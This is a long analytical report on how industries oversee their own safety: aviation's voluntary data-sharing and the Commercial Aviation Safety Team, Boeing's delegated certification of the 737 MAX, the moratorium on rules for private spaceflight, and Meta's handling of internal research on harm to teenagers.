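In the mid-1920s no federal law required American pilots to hold a licence or aircraft to pass an inspection. In *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, Downs describes an airline business that faced a sceptical public and had inadequate aircraft, no liability insurance and no network of airports. Industry leaders believed aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal action, and at their urging President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926 (FAA, 2012).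 The act made the Commerce Department responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents.

As Commerce Secretary, Herbert Hoover called aviation the only industry that favoured being regulated. Downs thinks this was not quite accurate, since aircraft makers distrusted each other and their lobby often could not agree on what to ask for. Still, aviation differed from the chemical companies and electric utilities that later offered voluntary programmes partly to avoid regulation.

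An airline gains from a rival's safety because a crash frightens passengers away from flying in general. As air travel grows, crashes become more frequent unless the accident rate falls. In the late 1990s, when Bozin was safety director of the airlines' trade association, the world's airlines had been losing about 1.4 aircraft per million flights for ten years (*Commercial Aviation Safety Team*). Boeing expected the number of large jets to nearly double by 2016, which at the same accident rate would mean losing almost one aircraft a week.

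Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* explains that airlines therefore agreed not to compete on safety, and they don't advertise that they are safer than their rivals. Cigarette companies had a similar agreement, but airlines, unlike them, still have their own reasons to be careful, because an airline that neglects safety may lose an aircraft and many customers. The agreement also makes it easier for airlines to warn each other about hazards.

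### Reporting mistakes without punishment

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which can't punish them, took over collecting the reports. It removes names and other identifying details before anyone else sees the reports. A pilot who reports within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension for breaking a rule. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation within the previous five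 years.

In the late 1990s the FAA began to support similar programmes at individual airlines. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a crew that landed on a taxiway in 2017 and reported it. The pilots explained that they could see only the taxiway lights, and it turned out that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. A crew afraid of punishment might not have reported the landing, and another crew could then have made the same mistake.

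Pilots can't report what they don't notice, so airlines also analyse data from flight recorders after ordinary flights. US Airways found from this data that many of its aircraft were approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, too fast and too steeply, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007). No crash or pilot's report had revealed the problem. The FAA changed the approach procedure, and the airport installed equipment to guide aircraft down at the right angle.

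Since 2007 the FAA and the airlines have pooled reports and recorder data in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. By 2018 its contributors accounted for 99 per cent of American airline operations. The Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) found in 2013 that the programme was still years away from predicting risks. In a later audit, DOT OIG (2021) found that the FAA did not let its own safety inspectors see national trends in the data. Airlines contribute because the data are kept confidential, but confidentiality also limits who can use the data.

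### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. A White House commission called for an 80 per cent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Boeing, the airlines' association and the main pilots' union had already formed their own safety group, which deliberately began without the government. In 1998 the group merged its work with the FAA's to form the Commercial Aviation Safety Team.

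The team has one chair from industry and one from government. Its members include airlines, manufacturers, unions, the FAA and NASA. They send senior people who can commit their organisations to act. Joining is voluntary, and nobody may pass on sensitive data without its owner's consent.

Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described the team's method in AeroSafety World (2007). The team first studied crashes in which pilots unknowingly fly a working aircraft into the ground, usually at night or in cloud. Analysts took ten well-documented crashes from several countries and reconstructed the chain of events in each, including errors that the official reports had missed. They proposed 106 remedies and scored each for effectiveness. A second group then assessed whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable, quick to introduce and acceptable to the public, which left eight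 projects.

The team estimated that its whole programme would cost industry and government $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year in accident costs. It rejected expensive proposals that would have added little safety. Most of the measures asked of airlines paid for themselves, as preventing explosions does for chemical companies.

### Terrain warnings

The most successful remedy for these crashes was a better cockpit alarm. Large American airliners had carried ground-proximity warnings since the mid-1970s, but the early systems measured only the height above the ground directly below, so they gave little notice of a steep slope ahead. Newer systems compare the aircraft's GPS position with a database of mountains and buildings.

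The industry group put the new alarm on its list of remedies in 1997. Three years into the ten-year plan, more than 6,000 American aircraft had one, according to FlightGlobal. The FAA made the system compulsory for airliners in 2000 and gave owners until 2005 to fit it to existing aircraft, so adoption across the fleet did not depend on voluntary action. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that, by early 2009, no aircraft with a working system had crashed in this way.

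Pilots then reported that the alarm sometimes sounded when they were in no danger. Airlines pooled their data on flights into Reno, Nevada, which is surrounded by mountains, and found that false alarms were common there. Pilots who hear many false alarms may start to ignore real ones. In 2010 the captain of a Pakistani airliner flew into hills near Islamabad despite repeated warnings, killing 152 people. Analysts used the shared data to find the cause of the false alarms, and the team agreed on two changes. Pilots now report fewer false alarms. A single airline would have found it much harder to tell a fault in the system from a few odd flights.

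### Did the risk fall by 83 per cent?

The FAA says the risk of dying on an American airline flight fell by 83 per cent from 1998 to 2008. The team won the Collier Trophy, a major aviation award, for this reduction, and the National Aeronautic Association repeats the figure in its award citation. Other measures produce different results for about the same period.

| What was measured | Period | Fall |
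|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents per departure, as a three-year average | 1997 to 2007 | about 65% |
| Past risk that the team's safety measures should remove, by its own estimate | up to 2007 | 73% |
| Fatality risk | 1998 to 2008 | 83% |

The first measure is closest to the commission's original target, which the industry missed. Even the 65 per cent figure may be too high, since the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the rate fell from one fatal accident in nearly 2 million departures to one in about 4.5 million, a drop of less than 60 per cent.

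The team later adopted fatality risk, which ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview* defines as follows:

fatality risk = sum, over all accidents, of the share of people on board who died ÷ number of flights

In calculating fatality risk, a crash that kills everyone on board adds 1 to the sum, and one that kills half of them adds 0.5. This is a sensible measure for passengers. In 2007, the only fatal accident by early October was a mechanic's fall from the door of a parked jet. It counted as much as a crash in the accident rate but would add almost nothing to fatality risk.

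The FAA doesn't explain how it averaged the years to get 83 per cent, which matters because crashes are rare. Nobody died on a scheduled American airline flight in 2007 or 2008. In February 2009, just after the period ended, a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing everyone on board.

A comparison over longer periods avoids this problem. From 1987 to 2000 the sum was 43.9, or about 3.1 a year. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) gives 13.9 for the next period, or 0.6 a year. The annual figure fell by about 81 per cent, without adjusting for changes in traffic, so the improvement lasted and was roughly as large as the FAA claims.

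It is harder to say how much of this improvement the team achieved. The FAA also credits "new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Flying also became safer almost everywhere. Worldwide, according to MIT News, passengers' risk of death per boarding halved between 1988–1997 and 1998–2007 and fell by another two-thirds in the following decade. The United States seems to have improved faster, but the rest of the world is a poor comparison group because many countries adopted the same equipment and some of the team's recommendations.

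The terrain alarm is the team's best-documented success, but crashes into terrain made up only 8.5 of the 43.9, so eliminating them would have cut the total risk by about a fifth. Pilots' loss of control in flight made up 26.4. The team addressed this mostly through training, procedures and features for new aircraft, whose effects are much harder to separate from those of everything else airlines were doing.

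American figures also leave out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, because foreign airlines were flying the aircraft.

### The Washington collision

After the Buffalo crash, American passenger airlines went almost 16 years without another major crash. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was on an official route that passed under the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying along the riverbank at the route's maximum height would have been only about 75 feet below a landing jet.

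The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the DCA midair collision. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress what the data had shown before the crash. The table's total number of encounters comes from Michigan Public (2025).

| Data | Close calls near the airport | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports, 2020 to 2024 | 85 reports involving helicopters | Airlines and the FAA reviewed such reports but did not identify the risk |
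| FAA proximity data, October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 encounters, about 390 a month | The shared programme had access but did not actively monitor them |
| Radar data, 2018 to 2025 | Helicopters on two routes came within 500 feet of aeroplanes 5.6 times a month | The FAA did not use them to track close encounters |

One FAA system for automatically detecting risky encounters flagged 874 events in the area over three years. FAA reviewers classified none as a near mid-air collision, because they were mainly checking whether anyone had broken a rule.

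PSA belonged to the shared programme but could not see the proximity or radar data. The Army did not belong to the programme and did not routinely analyse its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know how often its crews flew above the permitted height. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they were setting off collision alarms in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

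After a near miss in the same area in 2013, a group of air traffic controllers proposed moving or closing that part of the route. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on pilots' charts. The FAA refused because its charting rules reserved the term for hazards on the ground. Controllers said they were comfortable filing reports, but some FAA staff feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would not talk to investigators until her retirement was final.

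The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* names the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to review data and act on warnings among the causes. It lists the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor. The collision also shows a weakness of setting priorities by past deaths. Mid-air collisions made up 1.2 of the 43.9 in the team's early data, so the team addressed them after types of accident that had killed more people.

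### Why the scheme is hard to copy

Higgins suggests that AI companies set up something like the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, with a button in every product for reporting unsafe results. Airlines have an advantage over many other industries because everyone can see when they fail. Tobacco companies spent decades disputing what had killed their customers, but an airline can't deny a crash. It therefore can't protect its reputation for long by hiding hazards, and has more to gain from fixing them.

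The NTSB also makes it hard for companies or the FAA to control the explanation of a crash, because it is independent of both and publishes its findings. In the Washington case, it blamed the FAA even though the agency had repeatedly failed to provide information investigators requested.

The FAA's part in the safety team gives the voluntary work some force. Its inspectors check whether airlines have considered the risks the team identifies, and can watch an airline more closely if it hasn't. The agency can also make a good idea compulsory, as it did with terrain alarms. But the FAA also runs air traffic control, and over Washington the hazard was in its own airspace. The NTSB, which can only recommend changes, had long urged the FAA to require cockpit equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions. In November 2024 the FAA replied that it would not pursue further such requirements.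 According to the NTSB's simulation, the equipment could have warned the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds sooner than the alarm they had.

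## Aircraft and spacecraft makers: approving their own designs

Before a new airliner can carry passengers in the United States, the FAA has to certify that its design meets federal safety rules. Employees of the company that designed it do most of the checking on the agency's behalf. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites FAA data showing that in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

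### From individual engineers to whole companies

Congress has allowed this kind of delegation since the 1920s, and regulators in other countries delegate too. A manufacturer's engineers know their aircraft better than any official could, and the FAA doesn't have the staff to check everything itself.

For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, and a contact at the agency oversaw each engineer's work. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization, which delegates the work to a company instead of to individuals. Boeing received one in 2009, and about 1,500 of its employees came to act for the FAA. Boeing chose these employees with little involvement from the agency, and paid and supervised them. The rules required them to act independently of Boeing when doing the FAA's work.

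The change also put Boeing managers and advisers between the designees and the FAA's specialists, partly because the specialists had been getting too many questions. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that under the old one, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they did not decide as the FAA would. The engineer said the new system no longer had that check.

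The FAA planned to examine new and safety-critical designs itself and leave routine ones to the companies. But a team of aviation regulators that later reviewed its work counted only 45 people in the office overseeing Boeing, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. In February 2017, the month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, three unions representing FAA staff objected to plans to further reduce the agency's role in certification. They wrote that expecting a company with so much money at stake to always judge its own designs correctly "contradicts human nature".

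### One sensor and a four-second assumption

The MAX is an update of an airliner the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing was under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus model and gave the MAX larger engines, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose rose too steeply, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots.

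MCAS estimated the steepness from an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. The MAX had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it force the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally.

Whether regulators should accept such a design depended on what the pilots would do. The FAA's rules require failures with worse effects to be rarer, and a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract an unwanted push from MCAS, so it did not treat the system as safety-critical. Federal guidance allows pilots four seconds to respond. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic".

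In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Within hours the company asked the FAA to let it remove all mention of MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Boeing was therefore relying on pilots to react within seconds to a system that most of them had never heard of.

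Meanwhile the FAA was giving Boeing more of the certification work. In 2013 it had delegated 28 of 87 tasks on the MAX, or about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 per cent, including the review of MCAS safety documents, which it had at first kept for itself.

### What the designees did not pass on

The House committee found four matters that Boeing's designees knew about and, as far as it could discover, never reported to the FAA.

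| When | What designees knew | What Boeing did |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Staff feared that calling MCAS a new function would mean "a greater certification and training impact" | Described it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, with a designee's agreement |
| 2015 to 2018 | A test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS | Kept its assumption about pilots |
| 2016 | MCAS could activate repeatedly, and a test pilot had struggled with it in flight | Found "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments |
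| 2017 | An alert that should warn pilots when the two sensors disagree did not work on most MAX jets | Went on delivering the jets |

Boeing disputes the committee's account of the 2013 meeting, saying its staff agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The meeting record shows they agreed to use it internally.

A designee also asked in 2015 whether the failure of one sensor could set off MCAS. His colleagues largely dismissed the question, and the FAA never heard about it. The designees had therefore identified the two faults that later mattered most, the dependence on one sensor and the repeated activation. They were competent, and they spoke up inside the company. But the rules required them only to check whether a design met the requirements. They had no obligation to tell the FAA if a compliant design worried them.

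In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the designees who replied said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA had reason to expect this, because in 2015 it had settled a case with Boeing after finding that employees who should have been representing the agency were representing the company.

The DOT Office of Inspector General reviewed the certification in February 2021 and found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. This is more worrying than a broken rule, because it means the process itself could let a dangerous design through. Gates (2021) explains in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA relied on manufacturers to say which changes to an older model were significant, and Boeing did not list MCAS as one of them. FAA test pilots knew by the summer of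 2016 that Boeing had expanded the system. Boeing also mentioned the change in briefings to other FAA staff but played down its importance.

### The crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a faulty angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, MCAS began forcing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit realised what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. They landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain did not record how they had done it. The next day another crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

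Lion Air's maintenance was part of the problem. The photographs of the repair that the mechanic gave investigators turned out to show a different aircraft. Some commentators also blamed the pilots, although both had flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours. But certification is supposed to make sure that an aircraft can survive failed sensors and confused pilots.

The FAA then made its own mistake by letting the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and by sending airlines instructions for pilots that did not mention MCAS by name. According to the chairman's opening statement in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the agency calculated after the crash that MCAS could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. Even that estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly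 within ten seconds.

In January 2019 FAA engineers questioned Boeing about MCAS in detail. They concluded that nobody reading the company's safety assessment could have fully understood how the system worked. FAA managers were still reviewing the engineers' report on 10 March, when another faulty sensor set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

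### Did delegation fail, or its supervision?

The transport secretary asked five outside experts to examine how the FAA certifies aircraft, and they did not blame delegation. Their *Official Report of the Special Committee*, published in January 2020, judged the system effective and warned against any attempt to "systematically dismantle" it. Their main reason was that radical change could undermine the "collaboration and expertise" on which the system depends, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. They recommended improvements, including requiring manufacturers to have formal systems for managing safety risks. They also found that updated versions of old aircraft are not inherently less safe than new designs, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*.

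The safety record is the best evidence for their view. From 2010 to 2018 only one passenger died in an accident on an American airline, while the airlines made more than 10 million flights a year. But most of their aircraft had been certified before 2009, when the FAA or a foreign regulator dealt more directly with the engineers who acted for it. The record is therefore better evidence for delegating to individuals than to companies. The FAA also grounded Boeing's 787, which was developed under the newer system, after battery fires in 2013 that killed nobody.

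The experts had also left out some of the most damaging evidence, including messages in which Boeing employees called the MAX a "joke" and discussed hiding problems from regulators. One of the committee's leaders told reporters that examining emails was not part of its job, according to MarketBeat (2020).

Politicians' reactions mostly followed party lines. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House committee, said the experts had disproved the idea that the system was broken. Peter DeFazio, its Democratic chairman, replied that "346 people died because the system failed". DeFazio's staff wrote the House report, but it rests largely on Boeing's and the FAA's own documents, and the inspector general reached similar conclusions about the designees' lack of independence. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, which Republicans then controlled, were critical too. They found that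 Boeing had improperly influenced FAA tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

The MAX case is weak evidence against using company engineers, who noticed the dangers before anyone at the FAA did, but much stronger evidence against letting the company control what they tell the regulator. The FAA failed to supervise the work adequately, and the way it had delegated that work made supervision harder.

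Hiring more government engineers would not have fully solved the problem either. The House committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a survey of FAA certification staff, 56 per cent of respondents thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. However, only a quarter of the staff in the FAA's wider safety organisation answered the survey, and unhappy employees may have been the most likely to reply.

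### The 2020 law and the door plug

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addresses several of these failures. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The agency may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will react. The law also gives the FAA a say in who its designees are and allows larger fines for pressuring them. Earlier fines had been small. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that Boeing settled two cases involving pressure on designees for a total of $1.21 million.

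Boeing reorganised too, separating the managers of its designees from its design engineers in 2021 and, in 2022, appointing an ombudsperson to whom designees could take their problems.

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off. Nobody died. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts that should have held the panel in place, so the failure was in manufacturing, not design. The FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX jets a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026).

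The FAA itself had certified that the Alaska Airlines jet was safe to operate, so delegation was not to blame this time. Every new aircraft needs this airworthiness certificate as well as FAA approval of its general design, and the FAA had taken back the job of issuing the certificates for the MAX in 2019. But an official who inspects a finished aircraft can't easily see whether there are bolts behind a panel. *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), a report published that October by the DOT Office of Inspector General, concluded that those processes were not effective.

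The 2020 law had also ordered an outside review of Boeing, which came out seven weeks after the accident. The FAA expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and conducted over 250 interviews. Its report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, says that the reorganisation gave managers fewer opportunities to punish designees, but that they could still do so through pay and the rankings used to decide temporary layoffs.

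The panel also described something close to symbolic adoption. In 2009 Boeing told the FAA that it expected only small benefits from a formal safety management system, and that companies should ideally adopt such systems voluntarily, "obviating the need for regulatory action". In the 2015 settlement Boeing promised to introduce one, and the FAA accepted the system in 2020. By 2024 the written procedures matched international standards, but they were so complicated and changed so often that employees were unsure what they had to do. Senior managers also saw the company's safety culture differently from other staff. This doesn't prove that Boeing adopted the system for show, because a company that sincerely wanted it to work could also have written confusing procedures.

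The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone. The FAA accepts them all in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### What Boeing may approve now

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority to act on its behalf for three more years. That September it again began letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 jets. It had stopped allowing this for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025), which worked as a simple experiment. If Boeing's staff were more lenient than the government's inspectors, they should have reported fewer faults.

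The FAA found the results comparable over eight months, and since 20 July 2026 Boeing has been able to issue the certificates for all its new MAX and 787 jets (FAA, 2026). The comparison is reassuring about the final check, though Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was watching and may be less strict in a few years. The comparison also can't show whether designees would now report a dangerous design. The FAA says its inspectors will use their time to watch earlier stages of production, where they would have had a better chance of noticing missing bolts.

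The FAA still controls other decisions. Boeing has opened a new 737 production line but must complete an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from it (Johnsson and Ostrower, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, 2026). In 2026 the agency certified the 737-10, the largest MAX, which has what Boeing (2026) calls an enhanced angle-of-attack system. But the inspector general still lists two of the 14 recommendations from the 2021 review as open. One is to update the rule on changes to existing aircraft. Boeing had used that rule to certify the MAX as a new version of a 1960s design.

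### Private spaceflight

Companies that fly people into space do not need the government to approve their designs as safe for those on board. The FAA licenses private launches to protect people on the ground, but since 2004 federal law has barred it from making most rules to protect those on board. Passengers sign a form acknowledging that the government has not certified the spacecraft as safe. The FAA can restrict a design or practice only after that design or practice has killed or seriously injured someone on a private flight, or come close to doing so.

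Congress wanted to give a new industry time to learn. Nobody had much experience of private human spaceflight in 2004, and rules based on guesswork might have locked in poor designs or kept the industry from starting. The bar was due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times, most recently in 2024, and it now runs until 1 January 2028.

The case for waiting for injuries before making rules resembles Kehoe's argument for leaded petrol. Unlike people who breathed exhaust fumes, space passengers choose the risk. But they can consent to a danger only if the company has found and disclosed it, and few could judge a rocket's design for themselves.

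Voluntary standards fill some of the gap. The FAA published recommended practices for protecting people on board in 2014 and revised them in 2023. ASTM International, which writes technical standards for many industries, has had a committee on commercial spaceflight since 2016. A demanding customer can have more influence than voluntary standards. NASA made SpaceX meet its safety requirements before flying astronauts in the company's Dragon capsule, and that work also benefits Dragon's private passengers. The craft that have carried tourists on short trips to the edge of space did not have to meet comparable requirements.

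Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke apart on a test flight in October 2014 after the co-pilot unlocked its movable tail too early. The breakup killed him and badly injured the pilot. The NTSB blamed Scaled Composites, which built the craft, for failing to protect it against a single human error. The FAA could enforce its requirements on human error to protect people on the ground, but it waived them before the accident, after noticing that the company's hazard analysis did not meet them.

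## Social media: research on harm to users

No regulator has to approve a change to Instagram before it reaches teenagers. Social media companies also hold most of the evidence about their products' effects, because those products routinely record what people see and do. A drug company has to recruit patients for a trial, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can show millions of people a different feed and measure how they respond without telling them.

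Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology companies are more likely than most to notice harm and well placed to keep it quiet. Company scientists sign non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish. University researchers need an ethics board's approval to experiment on people, but journals have routinely waived that requirement for companies, even for experiments that tried to alter users' emotions or voting. Academics couldn't ethically repeat those experiments even if they had the means.

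### Who else may look

Until the mid-2010s, most platforms let academics collect large amounts of data. They restricted access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Privacy justified some caution, but access kept shrinking. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to track how posts spread. X, formerly Twitter, ended affordable access for academics and told some of them to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

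Researchers who do get data have to trust the company that supplies it. Researchers in Social Science One, a data-sharing scheme with Meta, waited almost two years for their data. They had produced several papers before anyone discovered that the data left out nearly half of the users it should have covered. Nothing suggests that Meta did this deliberately, but nobody outside the company had other data to check Meta's against.

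The data that companies share also mostly cover what users post and repost, and include little about how the software chooses what each person sees. As a result, academics have found it easier to study users than to study the product.

### What Facebook knew about teenagers

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave journalists and Congress thousands of pages of internal documents. On one slide from 2019, company researchers had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

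Facebook replied that the figure referred to girls who already had such issues. On 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. The company added that some of its studies involved only about 40 teenagers. These objections are fair, because a survey of teenagers' beliefs can't establish how Instagram affects them, but they are also good reasons to run a larger study and publish it.

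According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, another internal Meta study found that content close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5 per cent of what teenagers with body image problems saw, against 3.3 per cent for other teenagers. The software may have been making these teenagers' problems worse, or they may have gone looking for such posts. Outside researchers could not investigate which was true, because they had no access to what individual teenagers were shown.

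Haugen's leak seems to have made Meta warier of doing research. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports that the company sharply cut its internal research and data sharing afterwards. A cigarette company's lawyer explained the reason for such wariness in 1978, when he warned that unwelcome findings from a company's own laboratory could become evidence in a lawsuit.

### Allegations of buried research

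Meta had reportedly stopped some of its research before the leak. American school districts suing the company allege in court filings that it ended a project on Facebook's effects after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. Reuters reported on the filings in November 2025, in an article reproduced by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group.

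A weakness of the method is that people who give up Facebook know they have, and may report feeling better because they expect to. But a company that wanted to know the answer could have designed a better experiment. In its summary of the filings, the campaign group also accuses Meta of lying to a Senate committee in 2020, when senators asked whether it could tell if heavier use was correlated with more depression among teenage girls.

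Four Meta staff made similar accusations to Congress in 2025, this time about children using the company's apps and virtual reality headsets. They submitted internal documents and alleged that Meta had deleted or edited evidence of harm. They also said its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using the headsets. The documents show that employees had worried since 2017 that children were lying about their age to use headsets meant for older users.

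Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. The reply has some merit, because American law restricts what companies may collect about children under 13. But privacy is a better explanation for deleting a child's details than for editing a finding. If the allegations are true, Meta was more secretive than Exxon, whose scientists published some of their climate forecasts in journals.

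### What the trials of 2026 decided

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM, who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that her lawyers showed jurors internal documents in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and others described efforts to attract and keep children and teenagers. The companies argued that their services could not be blamed for complex mental health problems.

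The jury decided that the companies had failed to warn her of the risks. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports $3 million in compensation and punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Google said the case misunderstood YouTube, which it called a "responsibly built streaming platform", and planned to appeal, according to FOX Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

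A New Mexico jury reached a broader verdict the same month. It found that Meta had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its apps, and that the company had knowingly damaged children's mental health. The jury imposed $375 million in penalties, and in August a judge added $567 million, mostly to pay for treating young people. The total is small beside Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion (Ortutay and Yu, 2026, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*). Meta said it would appeal and that it had been "transparent about the challenges" of removing harmful content and people.

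Neither verdict establishes how much social media harms the average teenager. The Los Angeles jury judged what had happened to one woman, and the New Mexico jury found concealment of exploitation, not of studies on depression or body image.

A federal trial in Oakland, California, dealt more directly with the research. Four states, representing a larger group, alleged that Meta knew its apps were risky for children and hid this from the public (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). The Rhode Island Attorney General says the states' investigation found that Meta had documented the harm to children's mental health internally and failed to warn parents. The trial began on 18 August. Eight days later, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing, so the jury never ruled on the claim.

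In May, Meta also settled the first federal case brought by a school district, less than a month before trial, according to Gizmodo. In October it settled with a teenager partway through a trial, as Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports. The next federal school-district trial, involving Tucson, Arizona, is due in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026).

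### Undisclosed ties in leading journals

People might expect universities to supply the independent evidence that Meta's own researchers could not publish. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) tested how independent that evidence is. They collected 295 papers on social media, by 1,210 authors, from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals.

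To find each author's links with Meta, Google, Microsoft and X, the researchers searched a public database of research and the companies' own announcements of grants and fellowships. They counted three kinds of link: employment, funding, and co-authorship with company staff. They checked every employment and funding link by hand against a separate source. A paper counted as tied to industry if at least one author had a link within the journal's disclosure period, which ranges from three years at *Nature* to five at *Science*.

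| Evidence of a tie to industry | Share of the 295 papers | 95% credible range |
|---|---|---|
| A company employee is among the authors | 8% | 5 to 12% |
| The authors declare a competing interest | 13% | 10 to 17% |
| The tie appears anywhere in the paper | 20% | 15 to 25% |
| The researchers found a tie by any method | 49% | 43 to 55% |

More than half of the papers with ties didn't mention them. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a tie.

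Only 21 per cent of authors had industry ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of the years of company support. But scientists who had published six or more of these papers almost always had a tie. About a third of the papers with an academic editor had gone to an editor with ties, and none of the published papers disclosed this. After estimating the ties of anonymous reviewers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues concluded that only about one paper in five had no industry ties among its authors, editors or reviewers. That estimate is less certain than the 49 per cent, because it depends on anonymous reviewers being similar to the few who agreed to give their names.

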